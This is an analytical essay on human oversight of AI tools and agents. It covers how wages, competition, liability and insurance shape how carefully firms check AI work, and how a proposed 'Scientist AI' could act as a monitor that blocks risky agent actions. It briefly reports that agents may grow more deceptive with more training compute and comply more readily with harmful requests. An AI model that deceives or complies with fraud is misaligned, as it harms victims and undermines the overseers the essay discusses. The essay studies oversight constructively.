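Tools are safer than agents only if people catch the tools' mistakes. The safety report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a more favorable view of AI. The effort finding matters most for the labor-cost argument, although it concerns participants' own effort rather than an employer's money.

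People can also lose the ability to check AI's work. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. Something else might have caused the decline, but the result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the task was familiar. A survey of 666 people found that heavier users of AI rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. This is much weaker evidence, since people who dislike thinking through problems may use AI more.

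Adding even a skilled person to an AI system can make the results worse, as happened in advanced chess once the programs were strong enough. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor who fixes half of its errors but wrongly overrules 3% of its correct diagnoses raises the total to about 92. If a better system gets 98 right, the same doctor fixes one error and introduces about three, so the total falls to about 96.

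However, the average may not reflect how serious each error is. If the one error the doctor fixes would have killed a patient, and the three she introduces only lead to extra tests, patients are better off with her. Keeping a person involved therefore makes the most sense where she can recognize rare, severe mistakes, which a doctor who is out of practice is less likely to do.

The person in charge may also be the one who wants to do harm. Someone can use a tool to write fraudulent emails, but an agent can also find the victims, send the emails and answer replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots. An employer who wants to break the law with tools also needs employees willing to use them, and any employee could refuse or call the police. An employer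 who uses agents instead saves the wages and doesn't need the employees' cooperation.

### Could AI be useful without acting?

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, has proposed not building the most advanced AI as agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a drug shrinks a certain tumor.

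Training would reward the system for accurate probabilities instead of results in the world. In principle, each question has one correct probability given the data, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with agents, which they think become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. They also worry that a prediction could influence the event it describes, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, the system could predict what would happen if the system itself didn't exist.

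The obvious objection to an AI that only answers questions is that buyers would turn it into an agent. A company could ask which action is most likely to achieve its goal, have another program carry out the answer, and then ask again. The company has a strong incentive to do this if the alternative is paying a scientist $100 an hour to read the answers and act on them. Karnofsky's proposal for tools faced the same problem, and high wages make it worse.

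But the objection is weaker against the other main use that Bengio and colleagues propose for a Scientist AI, which is to check what agents do. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability was too high. Expensive labor could help here, because when human checkers cost a lot, companies have a reason to buy automatic ones and developers have a reason to invent them, just as costly farm labor led inventors to work on harvesters.

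Automatic checks still require human labor. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 actions, a person would have to review about 100 false alarms to find one real problem. At two minutes each, that takes more than three hours. The checker must also make different mistakes from the agent it monitors, or it will miss the agent's errors. The Scientist AI is meant to be different enough to avoid this, but the 2025 paper presents it as a research plan, so it still has to be shown to work in practice.

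### How expensive labor leads to less oversight

Higher wages give companies a reason to check AI's work less, as in the example of the accountant's tax return. This applies to tools as well as agents. An accountant who glances at a tool's draft for ten seconds and submits it has given up about as much control as one who uses an agent.

Competition makes it harder for a company to stay careful. If one firm spends an hour checking each return and its rival spends ten minutes, the rival can charge less, and clients may not notice the difference in quality for years. The safety report notes that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

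Saving labor now can also make oversight more expensive later. Senior lawyers learned to spot a bad contract partly by drafting contracts when they were junior. If firms give that work to AI and hire fewer juniors, fewer people will be able to check contracts in 15 years, and those who can will charge more. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. Tools that keep juniors employed would help, as long as the juniors still did enough of the thinking to learn from it.

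### Will lawsuits and accidents keep people checking?

Liability can fully offset the effect of higher wages if it makes companies pay enough for their mistakes. For the accountant's tax returns, where the risk of a serious error is 3.5% without any checking, the table shows the risk that remains when the firm checks only as long as checking saves it money:

| What an error costs the firm | Accountant costs $60 an hour | Accountant costs $120 an hour |
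|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1.7% | 3.5% (almost no checking) |
| $5,000 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| $10,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Doubling what the firm must pay for an error cancels the effect of doubling the wage. If the error does $5,000 of damage but the client can recover only half of that from the firm, the firm checks as little as if the wage had doubled.

There are several reasons companies may not pay the full cost. The safety report points out that it can be hard to tell who is responsible for an agent's mistake, especially when agents from different companies were involved. A firm also can't pay more than it has. One with $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage pays at most 1% of it, so liability is weakest against the worst outcomes. And a company might put an employee in charge of approving an agent's work mainly to have someone to blame. Courts could discourage this by asking whether the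 employee had enough time to do the job properly.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, because an insurer can pay for damage that would bankrupt the firm and can charge less to customers who check carefully. If it charges everyone the same, though, insured firms have even less reason to check. Correlated failures are another problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays out about $1 million in a typical year and rarely more than $2 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. The insurer would have to charge much more to cover such failures, or exclude them.

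Companies also learn from their own failures. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners, even though they approve fewer actions in advance, so experience with an agent's mistakes may teach people when to step in. This works well for small, frequent errors such as broken code, but badly for rare disasters. If cutting back on checks creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, a company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its managers could easily conclude that the checks were a waste of money.
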